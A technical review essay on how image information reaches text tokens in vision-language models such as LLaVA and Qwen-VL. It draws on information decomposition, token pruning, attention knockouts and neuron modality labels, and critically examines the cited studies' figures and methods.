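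The mismatch in early layers may also be smaller than it seems. Venhoff and colleagues compared image states with text features from the same layer. *LatentLens* (2026) compares them with the states of words in context and finds accurate descriptions at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks" for a patch of a church tower. Shanbhag and colleagues cite its finding that image states at the input most resemble text states from later layers. Language features from later layers might therefore describe an image token in layer 1 well, even if those from layer 1 do not. Even so, similarity to the nearest text usually increased with depth, consistent with the general trend towards convergence.

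Text can also use image information that never goes through this gradual change. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* compares the usual design with one in which each layer receives its own projection of the encoder's output. Text tokens attend to these image vectors, but no layer refines the image vectors from the previous layer, and the image vectors never attend to one another. These models scored close to the usual design on most benchmarks but well below it on reading text in images and on video, where combining information from several patches or frames matters more.

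Not every model shows convergence. In *EgoArgus*, Tang, Liu and Yen (2026) plotted average states for video and dialogue tokens in Qwen3.5-2B. The two were mixed at layer 5, visibly apart by layer 12 and still mostly apart at layer 24. The result comes from one small model, and the plot uses directions from a probe trained to predict which answer the model would choose. Those directions may show differences relevant to the answer but miss the overall distance between the modalities.

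Misleading text still lowered the model's accuracy despite the separation in that plot. Qwen3.5-2B answered 57% of questions about the video correctly with the dialogue removed, but only 16% when the dialogue contradicted the video.

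## How much image information has to cross

Under Huang and colleagues' hypothesis, a small portion of each token set's content can pass to the others. "Small" could refer to the share of image tokens that the text tokens need, the number of layers in which they need them, or the number of bits transferred. A transfer can be small by one measure and large by another.

In the car example, the number plate covers 29 of the 576 patches, so the text tokens may need only 5% of the image tokens. But they may need them right up to the last layer, for instance if the model attends to the plate again for each character it writes. An uncompressed picture of 336 by 336 pixels takes about 2.7 million bits, which is the most information about the picture that the image tokens can hold. The plate number's 36 bits are about one part in 75,000 of that, but without them the model could not distinguish between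 78 billion possible plates.

For a short answer, few bits nearly always have to cross. The image only has to resolve the uncertainty that remains once the question is known, which is at most one bit for "wood or metal?" and close to zero for the number of wheels on a car. This holds for any model, so it isn't evidence for the separation assumption. It is also only a minimum, and the text tokens may take up far more information than the answer requires, as the experiments with several questions about one image suggested.

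### Splitting the information between two sources

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. With two sources, such as an image $X_V$ and a text $X_L$, the total does not show which of them supplies the information. Partial information decomposition splits it into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either source supplies by itself. $U_V$ comes only from vision and $U_L$ only from language. $S$ is synergy, which the two sources supply only together.

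Two bits can illustrate all four. Suppose a photo shows a dog and a cat side by side. One bit records whether the dog is on the left or the right, and the other records whether the question is "Is the dog on the left?" or "Is the dog on the right?". The two bits are independent coin flips except in the third row below.

| What has to be predicted | Bits from the photo alone | Bits from the question alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
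|---|---|---|---|---|
| the side the dog is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique to vision |
| the side the question names | 0 | 1 | 1 | unique to language |
| the side the dog is on, if the question always names that side | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| the correct answer, yes or no | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergy |

The last row is an ordinary visual question, and at the input its answer is pure synergy. Suppose the question tokens attend to the photo in some layer, and their hidden states then encode the answer. If a researcher repeats the calculation with these hidden states in place of the question's words, the states alone predict the answer. The image tokens alone still cannot, because they come before the question and contain no information from it. The one bit of synergy has become one bit "unique to language", although the answer depends on the photo exactly as much as before.

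### An estimate of 82% for language

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, February 2026) applies this decomposition to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six types of GQA question as Zhang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues report that about 82% of the predictive information at the final layer is unique to language and that synergy stays below 2%. Information unique to vision is highest in the earliest layers and then declines, while information unique to language rises sharply from about layer 19.

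"Language" here means the average hidden state of the question tokens at a given layer. By the final layer, those tokens have had about thirty opportunities to attend to the image. The 82% therefore includes any image content they have absorbed, as in the dog example, and is not the share of the answer that comes from the words of the question. Wu, Zhang and Zhou likewise interpret the result to mean that the model translates visual evidence into language representations and then decides based on those.

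The estimate also has problems of its own. These are the final-layer results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in bits, with the synergy share calculated from them.

| Question type | Redundant | Language only | Vision only | Synergy | Total | Synergy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 19.03 | 9.0% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 31.99 | 11.1% |
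| Choose a relation | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 20.11 | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 25.60 | 3.2% |
| Logical question | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 13.62 | 2.6% |
| Query an attribute | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 23.32 | 2.5% |

Synergy is above 2% in every row. It averages 1.28 bits, so "2%" may be a slip for 2 bits.

The totals are implausibly large. A question such as "Are there either women or men that are running?" has a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, yet the estimate for logical questions is 13.62 bits. Even if all of the roughly 900 samples per task had different answers, telling them apart would take less than 10 bits. This may be partly because the paper defines the target $Y$ in two ways, once as the task's label and once as the score the model gives to the correct answer. A continuous score can carry more bits than a label,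 but those bits describe the model's confidence, not the answer.

The split into four parts is questionable too. Researchers can estimate the information from each source alone and from both together, which gives three quantities for four unknowns, so they need an extra rule. Wu, Zhang and Zhou set the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values:

$$R = \min\{I(X_V;Y),\ I(X_L;Y)\}$$

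This leaves the weaker source with no unique information, so either $U_V$ or $U_L$ must be zero. Both are above zero in the table for five of the six question types, which is possible only if the figures average estimates that differ in which source was weaker. Applying the rule directly to the table's averages gives about 75% for language and 12% for synergy.

A knockout experiment in the same study gives a more direct check. Wu, Zhang and Zhou stopped the question tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image in all 32 layers. The language part changed by between −3.3% and +9.5%, rising for three of the six question types. It should have fallen sharply if it consisted largely of translated image content. They attribute the increases to the model compensating for the blocked route, but it seems more likely that the estimator does not detect image content in the question tokens very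 well.

They also found slightly more information unique to vision for four of the types, and suggest that it had become "trapped" in the image tokens. But if the image comes first, as it usually does in LLaVA prompts, the block cannot change the image tokens, so the information those tokens hold about a fixed answer, $R + U_V$, should not change either. For relation questions, however, it rose from 0.87 to 1.00 bits. The increase must come from a target that changes with the model's output, or from estimation error.

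The trajectories are very similar in the two LLaVA models, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 across layers. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain their shape, though a biased estimator could produce the same shape in two related models. Wu and his co-authors advise caution about absolute bit values and trust the order of the components more. The same caution applies to the 82%, since it is a ratio of such values.

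### How few image tokens are enough

It is easier to count tokens than bits, because researchers can remove image tokens, or hide them from the text, and measure accuracy.

In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) ranked the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by the strength of their attention links with the text tokens. Performance stayed stable when they hid the lowest-ranked 90% from the text tokens, but accuracy on TextVQA fell by more than half when they hid the top 10%. The hidden tokens stayed in the sequence, and other image tokens could still attend to them, so the experiment measures how many image tokens the text tokens need to attend to directly, not how much of the image the model needs.

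Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, went further and deleted image tokens. In each layer, they tested how much the last token's attention output changed when it could not attend to a given image token. Once some token had a noticeable effect, they kept only the tokens with the largest effects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left an average of 10.3 of the 576 image tokens, and accuracy on GQA fell by only 0.7 points. Their complete method, which also removes most attention to the image in early and late layers, lowered the model's score from 62.0 to 60.3 on GQA and from 58.2 to 55.2 on TextVQA. InternVL2.5-8B's GQA score fell more, from 63.6 to 58.8.

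Ten tokens are under 2% of the image set, but they can hold much more than 2% of what the picture shows. The image encoder has already combined information from different patches, and each remaining token is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A low token count therefore means that a few positions can supply the image information needed, but it puts no useful limit on how much information passes to the text.

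The count also depends on choosing the right tokens, and attention is an unreliable way to choose them. *DRAMA* (2026) studies models that refine a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it token by token. It finds that the top 1% of image tokens receive about 47% of the attention to the image. The most attended patch receives a consistent share across the dataset, which suggests that it is more likely an attention sink than a part of the picture that matters for the question.

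In *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), the model identified a carrot, a potato or a spoon with 40% to 80% confidence in patches with low attention scores, while some patches with high scores yielded unrelated words such as "cat". When Fan and colleagues kept the ten tokens that received the most attention from the last token, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.4 on MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers. Choosing tokens by their effect on the attention output, which takes the value vectors into account, raised the score to 31.9.

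Image tokens with only weak semantic content may still be worth keeping. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that protecting such tokens from deletion sometimes maintained or improved performance. Some of them may serve as attention sinks, in which case removing them would hurt performance even though no information about the picture was lost.

### When the image tokens stop mattering

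Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, looked for the layer after which they could delete every image token without lowering accuracy. They call it the information horizon. Its position depends on both the task and the model:

| Model | Layers | Horizon for general questions | Horizon for reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 15–16 | 24 |
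| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 | about 27 |

A licence plate belongs in the last column. In Qwen2.5-VL, the text positions would need access to the image tokens in almost every layer, even though they need only 36 bits of information from those tokens.

The horizon also varies between general benchmarks. When Fan and colleagues deleted all image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from layer 20 onwards, well past the horizon in the table, accuracy on GQA still fell from 61.95 to 59.13. Deleting them from layer 26 onwards lowered it only to 61.91.

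To explain the horizon, Wu, Wang and colleagues define the information in image token $k$ at layer $i$ as

$$I_i(V_k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the correct answer when token $k$ is the only image token left after layer $i$, and $p_{\text{text}}$ is the probability with no image tokens left. This quantity approaches zero in later layers for all image tokens. After the fourteenth layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting image tokens at random worked at least as well as any of the selection methods tested.

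They describe this as information vanishing from the image tokens, but the formula does not measure what those tokens contain. It measures what a token adds to the text states at the same layer, and those states have been attending to the image in every layer before it. If the question tokens already hold the plate number at layer 24, a patch that shows the plate adds nothing and scores zero, even if its own hidden state still encodes every character. (The score also misses information spread over several patches, such as a character that straddles two of them, because it tests one token at a time.)

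If deleting the image tokens in a late layer doesn't change a model's answer, that doesn't mean little image information crossed into the text tokens. One model might copy a plate number from a photo into its question tokens by layer 24, while another ignores the photo and guesses. Deleting the image tokens at layer 25 would change neither answer. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to delete the tokens much earlier.

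Deleting image tokens in early layers sharply lowers performance. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared pruning methods at equal average numbers of image tokens per layer. One method removes all of them at a single depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, an average of 192 tokens means removal after about layer 11, and an average of 64 means removal after about layer 4. With this method, the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 51.3 when the tokens were removed after about layer 11, and to 25.2 when they were removed after about layer 4. The model therefore needs the image tokens before layer 16, although it can do without them afterwards, as one would expect if the text tokens take up their content in between. The patching experiments on Qwen3-VL support this explanation, since its text states were usually enough for a correct answer when the image was only noise.

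Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, also say that later pruning works because the image information has already been transferred. Their method reduces LLaVA's computation by about 65% without a loss in performance. They also report that image tokens have only 0.03% of the importance of instruction tokens for the model's predictions. Their measure multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss, then credits the result to the token that receives the attention. When the last token attends to an instruction token that has absorbed image content, the instruction token gets the credit. So neither the 0.03% nor the 82% measures how much the image or the words matter.

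Removing all image tokens at a fixed layer can still lower accuracy when the task is to read text. With half of all image tokens removed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on average, the model scored 82.7% on TextVQA when a random few were kept in the late layers and 76.3% when none were. For such questions, the transfer of image information is apparently not complete until very late in the model.

### Disagreement about the early layers

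Several researchers divide the network into stages. They broadly agree that the late layers work mainly on text, but disagree about the early layers. Yin and colleagues conclude that most visual information enters the instruction tokens in the first few layers. Wu, Zhang and Zhou likewise describe visual information entering the question tokens in layers 0 to 10, followed by consolidation up to layer 20 and then a decision based on language.

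Fan and colleagues propose a different sequence for LLaVA-1.5. In their account, the early layers only identify the type of task from the text, while the image tokens act as attention sinks. Image content crosses from a few tokens in the middle layers, starting at about layer 9. The late layers then turn the result into fluent language. For example, when the researchers asked the model for the text in a photo of a jeweller's sign, the logit lens gave "Lux", the start of the shop's name, at layer 25. By the final layer, the most likely first word was "The", which begins a full sentence.

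The evidence comes from a useful control for knockouts. The control keeps the total attention weight on the image but directs all of it to one randomly chosen image token, whereas a knockout blocks attention to the image. The table gives accuracy on GQA, which was 61.95 in the intact model.

| Layers changed | Attention to the image blocked | Attention merged onto one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
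| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |

Most of the damage from blocking early layers seems to come from disturbed attention weights, not missing image content. From layer 2 to layer 7, the system prompt could take over as the attention sink with almost no loss. In the middle layers, merging lowered accuracy to 49.42, compared with 51.73 for blocking, as expected if those layers need content from particular patches.

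This strengthens the objection that Zhang and colleagues' first drop occurs because early knockouts damage the model, not because they deprive it of information. It also weakens the case that LLaVA's question tokens must take in general image content at the start. It doesn't refute that case, because Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the answer, which can fall while accuracy stays the same. A single image token may also carry some information about the whole scene from the image encoder. But the merging experiment has the better control, and it suggests that the image information LLaVA-1.5 needs for short answers crosses mostly in the middle layers.

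### One word or a whole caption

To give a one-word answer, the model makes a single decision and then no longer needs the image. When it writes a caption, it may have to use the image again for each of the many details it mentions.

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all image tokens after a chosen layer in models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. Early removal did fairly little harm to one-token multiple-choice answers but made captions much worse. Captions approached their normal quality only when the image tokens remained until the later layers.

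When Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens very early, models that wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning before the answer did worse than models that answered at once. The captions degraded most and the summaries least. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that the prompt's tokens hold a picture's overall character but few of its details.

Another way to separate the two kinds of answer is to let the model process the prompt, then delete the image tokens' stored keys and values before it continues writing. Fan and colleagues found that this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score from 31.2 to 26.1, but its GQA accuracy only from 62.0 to 61.7. The GQA result was almost guaranteed, because the model predicts the first token of its answer while the image is still available, and most GQA answers are a word or two. The MM-Vet result is more informative because it involves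 longer answers. The model kept about five-sixths of its score, so the text positions had already taken in much, but not all, of what those answers needed.

Fine-tuning can change these depths. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens after a given layer and fine-tuned the models to imitate the outputs of the complete model. This restored most of the lost captioning performance at most depths. The recovery was much smaller for open questions about charts, perhaps because a single wrong digit makes an answer count as wrong. A model can evidently learn to move image content into the text earlier than it normally does. The layer after which image tokens can be removed harmlessly without fine-tuning therefore shows when the transfer happens in that model, not when it has to happen.

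### Whether image tokens need to attend to each other

In the car example, 166,176 of the 170,820 permitted attention links in each head run between image tokens. To test whether a model needs these links, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAISA*, trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the usual data but without any attention among image tokens inside the language model. The feed-forward steps still processed each image token, and text tokens could still attend to the image.

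The altered model did at least as well as the original on all six reported benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on POPE (86.8 to 86.9) to 2.6 points on OK-VQA, which tests questions that require outside knowledge (53.4 to 56.0). The image encoder had presumably already done most of the necessary mixing between patches.

These results fit poorly with the separation assumption. On these benchmarks, a model can be trained to work without the image-to-image links that the assumption keeps, but it still needs the text-to-image links that the assumption drops.

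Existing models also lose little when researchers remove attention among image tokens in early layers without retraining. Fan and colleagues first merged attention from text onto one image token in layers 1 to 7. When they also blocked attention among the image tokens, GQA accuracy fell from 61.51 to 60.78. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image states at later layers with those from earlier ones and got almost the same captions. The layers in between had evidently changed little that mattered for the captions, although the text tokens still had to attend to the image tokens at that depth.

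Yin and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the deeper layers, where they believe image tokens combine the remaining visual information. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they blocked either attention among image tokens or attention from instruction tokens to the image, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the first effect to the second. It rose from about −0.5 in early layers to nearly 1.2 in deeper ones. But the ratio could rise because the second effect shrinks. If the instruction tokens already have the visual information they need, blocking their attention to the image has little effect, and even slight damage from blocking attention among image tokens will produce a high ratio. The result shows which block does more harm at a given depth, but not how much harm either does.

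Reading text and following videos may be exceptions. The six benchmarks in Yuan and colleagues' comparison test neither, and a similar design in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* did much worse on both. Reading a licence plate, for example, could still require attention among image tokens, because a character may extend over two patches and the order of the characters matters.

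## When separate token sets are a usable approximation

Researchers can treat image and text tokens as separate sets when the approximation is accurate enough for their purpose. They may want to label neurons by the positions where they are active, explain an answer by token position, reduce computation by skipping attention between the sets, or build a model that restricts this attention from the start. Image information that reaches the text positions matters for all of these uses, but it doesn't always make the result unusable.

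### Neuron labels

Huang and colleagues count a neuron's activations at text positions towards its importance for text. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.0 on the text tokens and 0.6 on the image tokens. By these averages, the neuron matters more for text. But if removing the image and keeping the same words lowers its text average to 0.2, then 80% of its text score depended on the image, and the remaining 0.2 is lower than its image score.

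The neuron is active at text positions, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it mainly processes text. A researcher who switched it off to study how the model handles language would also remove a response to the picture.

However, removing the image also shortens the prompt, and a question about a missing picture may put the model in an unusual state. A run with an unrelated picture of the same size helps separate these effects from the effect of the image's content. If the neuron averages 0.7 in that run, then 0.5 of its original 1.0 depends on there being some image in the prompt, and 0.3 depends on which image it is.

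### Testing the labels

Huang and colleagues report no comparison of this kind, so we don't know how many of MINER's labels one would support. Researchers could find out with existing models.

The simplest test changes the image and keeps the text fixed. If no information crossed between the sets, every activation at a text position would be identical from one image to the next. Huang and colleagues already have suitable data, because they kept the captioning instruction for COCO fixed while the images varied, in order to get an approximately image-only dataset. Any variation in a neuron's text score across those prompts must come from the images. (The images should all be the same size, so that the question stays at the same distance from any text before the image.)

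A single instruction can't show how strongly the neuron responds to words, so a better version would pair every one of, say, 50 images with every one of 50 questions. The score of neuron $n$ at the text positions, for image $x$ and question $q$, then splits into

$$s_n(x,q) = \mu_n + \alpha_n(x) + \beta_n(q) + \gamma_n(x,q)$$

where $\mu_n$ is the overall average, $\alpha_n$ varies only with the image, $\beta_n$ varies only with the question, and $\gamma_n$ depends on the combination. Under strict separation, $\alpha_n$ and $\gamma_n$ are zero for every neuron. In practice, a neuron with nearly all of its variance in $\beta_n$ deserves its text label even if a little image information arrives, while a large $\alpha_n$ means that it responds to the picture from text positions.

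A large $\gamma_n$ would be the most awkward result for labeling neurons by modality. For example, a neuron might be active at the word "dog" only when the picture also shows a dog. Its score could fall by 80% without the image and by 80% with a different word, so the score can't be divided into image and text shares, and neither label fits the neuron.

Another test enforces separation in the model by blocking attention between the token sets in every layer. The researcher then recomputes the scores and checks whether MINER still selects the same neurons. If it selects 2% of neurons each time, two unrelated lists would share about 2% of their members. Two halves of the same dataset would also produce somewhat different lists, so the realistic maximum is below 100%. If the normal and blocked lists overlap as much as the lists from the two halves, attention between the sets makes no practical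 difference to the selection.

Comparing the lists of neurons directly is better than comparing the damage done by masking them. In MINER's ablations, masking 1% of neurons had little effect, and masking 5% nearly made the model collapse. With such an abrupt change, masking two quite different lists could do similar damage.

A low overlap would be hard to interpret, because blocking can create abnormal hidden states as well as removing image content. Fan and colleagues' merging experiment showed how much this matters in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5. The result of an intervention can also depend on what replaces the missing signal. In MINER, performance fell further when Huang and colleagues set the selected neurons to a slightly negative value instead of zero, although the same change to random neurons had no effect.

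To reduce the risk, researchers could keep the attention weights from the normal run but replace the image tokens' value vectors with averages over many images. The text tokens would then receive a typical image contribution with nothing specific to the picture. If the list changed under the block but not with the averages, the labels would probably not depend on the content of particular images. The change would more likely come from disruption, or from the loss of a general signal that an image is present.

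Repeating these tests for each layer would show in which layers the labels are reliable. Most of MINER's neurons are in early layers, and Saporita and colleagues found that text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, a successor to the model that MINER examined, take up image information mainly in the middle layers. If Qwen2-VL works the same way, many of MINER's labels could be right despite the exchange of information between tokens. However, *MODA* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lower layers of existing models lean disproportionately towards cross-modal attention. Attention weights alone can't show whether the early-layer labels are right, but a layer-by-layer comparison with different images could.

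A researcher could avoid blocking by taking text scores from prompts that put the text first and image scores from prompts that put the image first. The causal mask would then prevent the scored positions from attending to the other modality. If MINER selected much the same neurons this way as from ordinary prompts, the labels would be reliable. If it selected different ones, the ordinary text scores would depend partly on the image, though perhaps only on its presence, so the run with an unrelated picture would be useful here too. This method would miss neurons that respond to a combination of image and text, because none of the positions it uses have access to both.

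### Explaining an answer by position

Some explanations of an answer separately add up what the last token receives from the image positions and from the text positions. In the car example, if the image positions add 10 points to the score of the plate's first character and the question positions add 30, the answer looks three-quarters textual. If swapping in a photo of a different car then lowers those contributions to 0 and 5, 35 of the 40 points depended on the picture.

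The original split still correctly describes where the last token got its information. It would help someone decide which hidden states to patch, or which stored keys and values to keep in memory. But it is misleading as a measure of how much the model relied on the photo. A radiologist who used it to check whether a model had used the scan could reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

In some cases, a token's position matches the modality of the information it holds. If the image comes before all text, its positions hold only image information at every layer. In the first layer, text tokens receive only textual information from other text positions, because the value vectors are computed directly from the input embeddings. The task also matters. In Qwen3-VL, attributing information by token position would usually give the right modality for recognition questions, but would give text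 for questions about spatial relations.

Running the model with a different image is an easy way to check any such explanation. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model wasn't using the image, even if the token positions suggest it was.

### Skipping links to save computation

Assuming separation is a poor way to save computation on an ordinary question about one image. In the car example, skipping the attention links between image and text tokens would remove only 2.7% of the permitted links and leave the model unable to use the photo. Nearly all the other links run between image tokens, and Yuan and colleagues trained a model without them.

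For long inputs that mix video with text, however, skipping the links between the sets could save a lot of computation. If a quarter of the tokens are text and are spread evenly through the input, those links make up about 37.5% of all permitted links.

In *MMInference*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for links that a model can skip while it processes a long prompt. With 128,000 tokens, the largest 5.78% of attention weights covered 95% of the attention on average in LongVILA, a model for long videos. In text-only models, the figure was 1.79%. A model can therefore skip most links if a method can predict which ones matter.

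Which links carried most of the attention depended on the modality. In some heads, video tokens attend along evenly spaced lines, which reflect the regular layout of positions within frames and of frames within the video. Links selected using text tokens worked well for other text but missed much of the attention in the video. Links selected using one stretch of video also worked for later stretches, even with text in between. Token sets are a good unit of analysis in this limited sense, because tokens of the same modality attend in similar ways.

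This regularity doesn't mean that attention stays within the sets. Li and colleagues sort heads into four types, according to whether the attention pattern changes at the border between modalities among the tokens that attend, the tokens they attend to, both, or neither. When it changes in both, the attention matrix divides into visibly distinct blocks, and MMInference searches for a suitable pattern in each one, including the blocks for attention between text and video. A distinct block need not be empty, and none of the four types is defined by attending to only one modality.

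Some heads may still attend within only one modality. If the image comes first, researchers would have to look for these heads in the text rows, since image tokens attend only to image tokens in every head. Finding many such heads would not justify assuming separation, because a single head that attends to the image can bring image content into a text token. But a model could skip cross-set attention in the heads that don't use it, which would save less computation than full separation.

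MMInference saves much more computation than that while still letting the token sets exchange information. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it used 41.3% of the usual computation and averaged 59.4 on video benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for full attention. It processed million-token prompts up to 8.3 times as fast. Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could find an image inserted in a long video with text documents scattered through it. A version without the patterns for modality borders did worse than the complete method. That version may still have computed some attention between text and video, so the result shows that those links need separate treatment but doesn't show what would happen without them.

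### Building models with less exchange

Designers can also restrict the exchange between image and text tokens before training, so that the model learns to work within the limits. In the most direct comparison, which is now old, Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trained models on captioned web images and varied which tokens could attend to which (*Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*). They then tested whether each model could find the right photo for a caption among 1,000 photos from Flickr30k. The table shows the percentage of captions for which the right photo ranked first.

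| Attention | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal (each modality attends to the other) | 41.9 | 59.1 |
| Merged (every token can attend to both) | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Only text attends to the other modality, 24 heads | 33.6 | 52.5 |
| Only the image attends to the other modality, 24 heads | 31.6 | 46.3 |
| Modality-specific (no attention between the two) | 16.9 | 15.4 |

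The cross-modal model also had layers in which each modality attended to itself. The modality-specific model had the same number of parameters and the same training losses, so its low score must come from the lack of exchange between modalities. It still combined the two modalities at the very end, where a classifier received one summary vector from each. A model with one cross-modal layer after five modality-specific layers scored 33.1%, about twice as high as the modality-specific model.

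Separate processing can do better than 16.9%. A simpler model that encoded the caption and the photo separately reached 25.4% after learning to tell the correct pair from 1,024 mismatched ones. Separate encoding is also useful for search, because a system can compute each photo's features once and reuse them for every caption. Hendricks and colleagues note that this would make such models attractive for large collections if they were more accurate.

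These scores do not predict how well models like LLaVA would work with separate token sets. A retrieval model can encode the caption and image separately because it compares the results at the end. In a token-insertion model with the image first, if text tokens could not attend to image tokens, no information from the image could reach the answer, however long the model was trained.

Instead of forbidding the exchange, a designer can narrow it. Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, did this for models that classify video clips from sound and pictures. In the layers with exchange, the tokens of each modality attend only to their own set and to a few shared fusion tokens, four by default. Each modality updates its own copy of the fusion tokens $z_{\text{fsn}}$, and the model averages the two copies before the next layer:

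$$z_{\text{fsn}}^{\ell+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat z_{\text{fsn, video}}^{\ell+1} + \hat z_{\text{fsn, audio}}^{\ell+1}\right)$$

Nagrani and colleagues report that restricting attention between token sets matched or outperformed unrestricted attention, with less computation. Naming the kind of event in a ten-second clip evidently doesn't require much exchange between the sets. Reading aloud a photographed page of text might require far more, but they didn't test anything comparable.

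The bottleneck design also shows that labels based on position can mislead. Audio tokens never attend directly to video tokens, so direct attention between the two sets is exactly zero in every layer. But after the first layer of exchange, the fusion tokens contain information from both modalities, and from the next layer on, the audio tokens can take up visual content from them. A neuron active at an audio position may therefore be responding to visual content. Chameleon's end-of-image token provides a similar route, though this one emerged in training rather than by design.

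A neuron's position reliably indicates its modality only in layers before the modalities exchange information. Nagrani and colleagues also built versions in which the early layers process each modality alone. In *Sparse Fusion for Multimodal Transformers*, Ding, Rich and colleagues (2021) give each modality a complete transformer of its own, then merge neighbouring tokens to shorten the output before allowing attention across modalities. They report comparable accuracy on audio-visual and sentiment classification with up to six times less computation and memory. The separation assumption is exactly true in the separate layers of such models, so identifying a neuron's modality there requires no test beyond checking its position.

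### Separate weights with shared attention

Other designs keep the parameters for each modality apart but leave attention open. *VLMo* (2021) has separate feed-forward networks for images and text in its lower layers and a joint one at the top, with self-attention shared throughout. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, extend this to nearly all weights. If $m(i)$ is the modality of the token at position $i$, then

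$$q_i = W_Q^{m(i)} h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K^{m(i)} h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V^{m(i)} h_i$$

The softmax still runs over the whole sequence, so a text token can attend to an image token even though its query and the image token's key come from different matrices.

In a setting modelled on Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model with separate weights for images and text matched an ordinary model of the same size with 55.8% of the training computation. Separate feed-forward networks alone brought a large improvement, especially for images. Separate query, key and value matrices saved about another third of the computation for images and a tenth for text, while separate normalisation made almost no difference. Images and text apparently benefit from different processing, but the model still lets them exchange information in every layer. *TwinVLA* (2025), which presents a model for two-armed robots that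 draws on this design, describes the shared attention as letting each modality attend directly to the others.

A neuron's modality label may reveal little about the content it responds to. In a Mixture-of-Transformers model, a neuron in the image network runs only at image positions, so the label "image" is correct by construction. But if a description precedes the image, attention can carry information from the description into the image tokens, and the neuron might respond to one of its words.

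MODA splits attention into attention within each token set and attention between sets, each with its own softmax and mask, to improve the exchange between the sets. Heavy attention to text therefore no longer takes weight away from the image. Together with a step that maps one modality's keys towards the other's space, this raised the average score on vision-centred benchmarks from 38.0 to 54.3.

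### What retraining can and cannot show

If a model succeeds when exchange between image and text tokens is restricted, the task can be learned under that restriction, but an ordinary model may still use the restricted links. For example, Serra and colleagues' fine-tuning of Chameleon showed that captioning does not require the link through the end-of-image token, although the original model relied on it.

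The results with bottlenecks therefore do not support MINER's labels. Qwen2-VL was trained with attention open between image and text. Whether its text positions hold image content depends on what it learned in that training, not on what it could have learned under other attention rules, so only tests on the trained model can answer the question.

A designer who wants neurons with clear modality labels can also train a model that keeps the modalities separate up to a known layer. The loss in accuracy would depend on the task. It might be close to zero for classifying clips, but in Hendricks and colleagues' retrieval test, delaying the exchange between modalities until the last of six layers made the model clearly less accurate.
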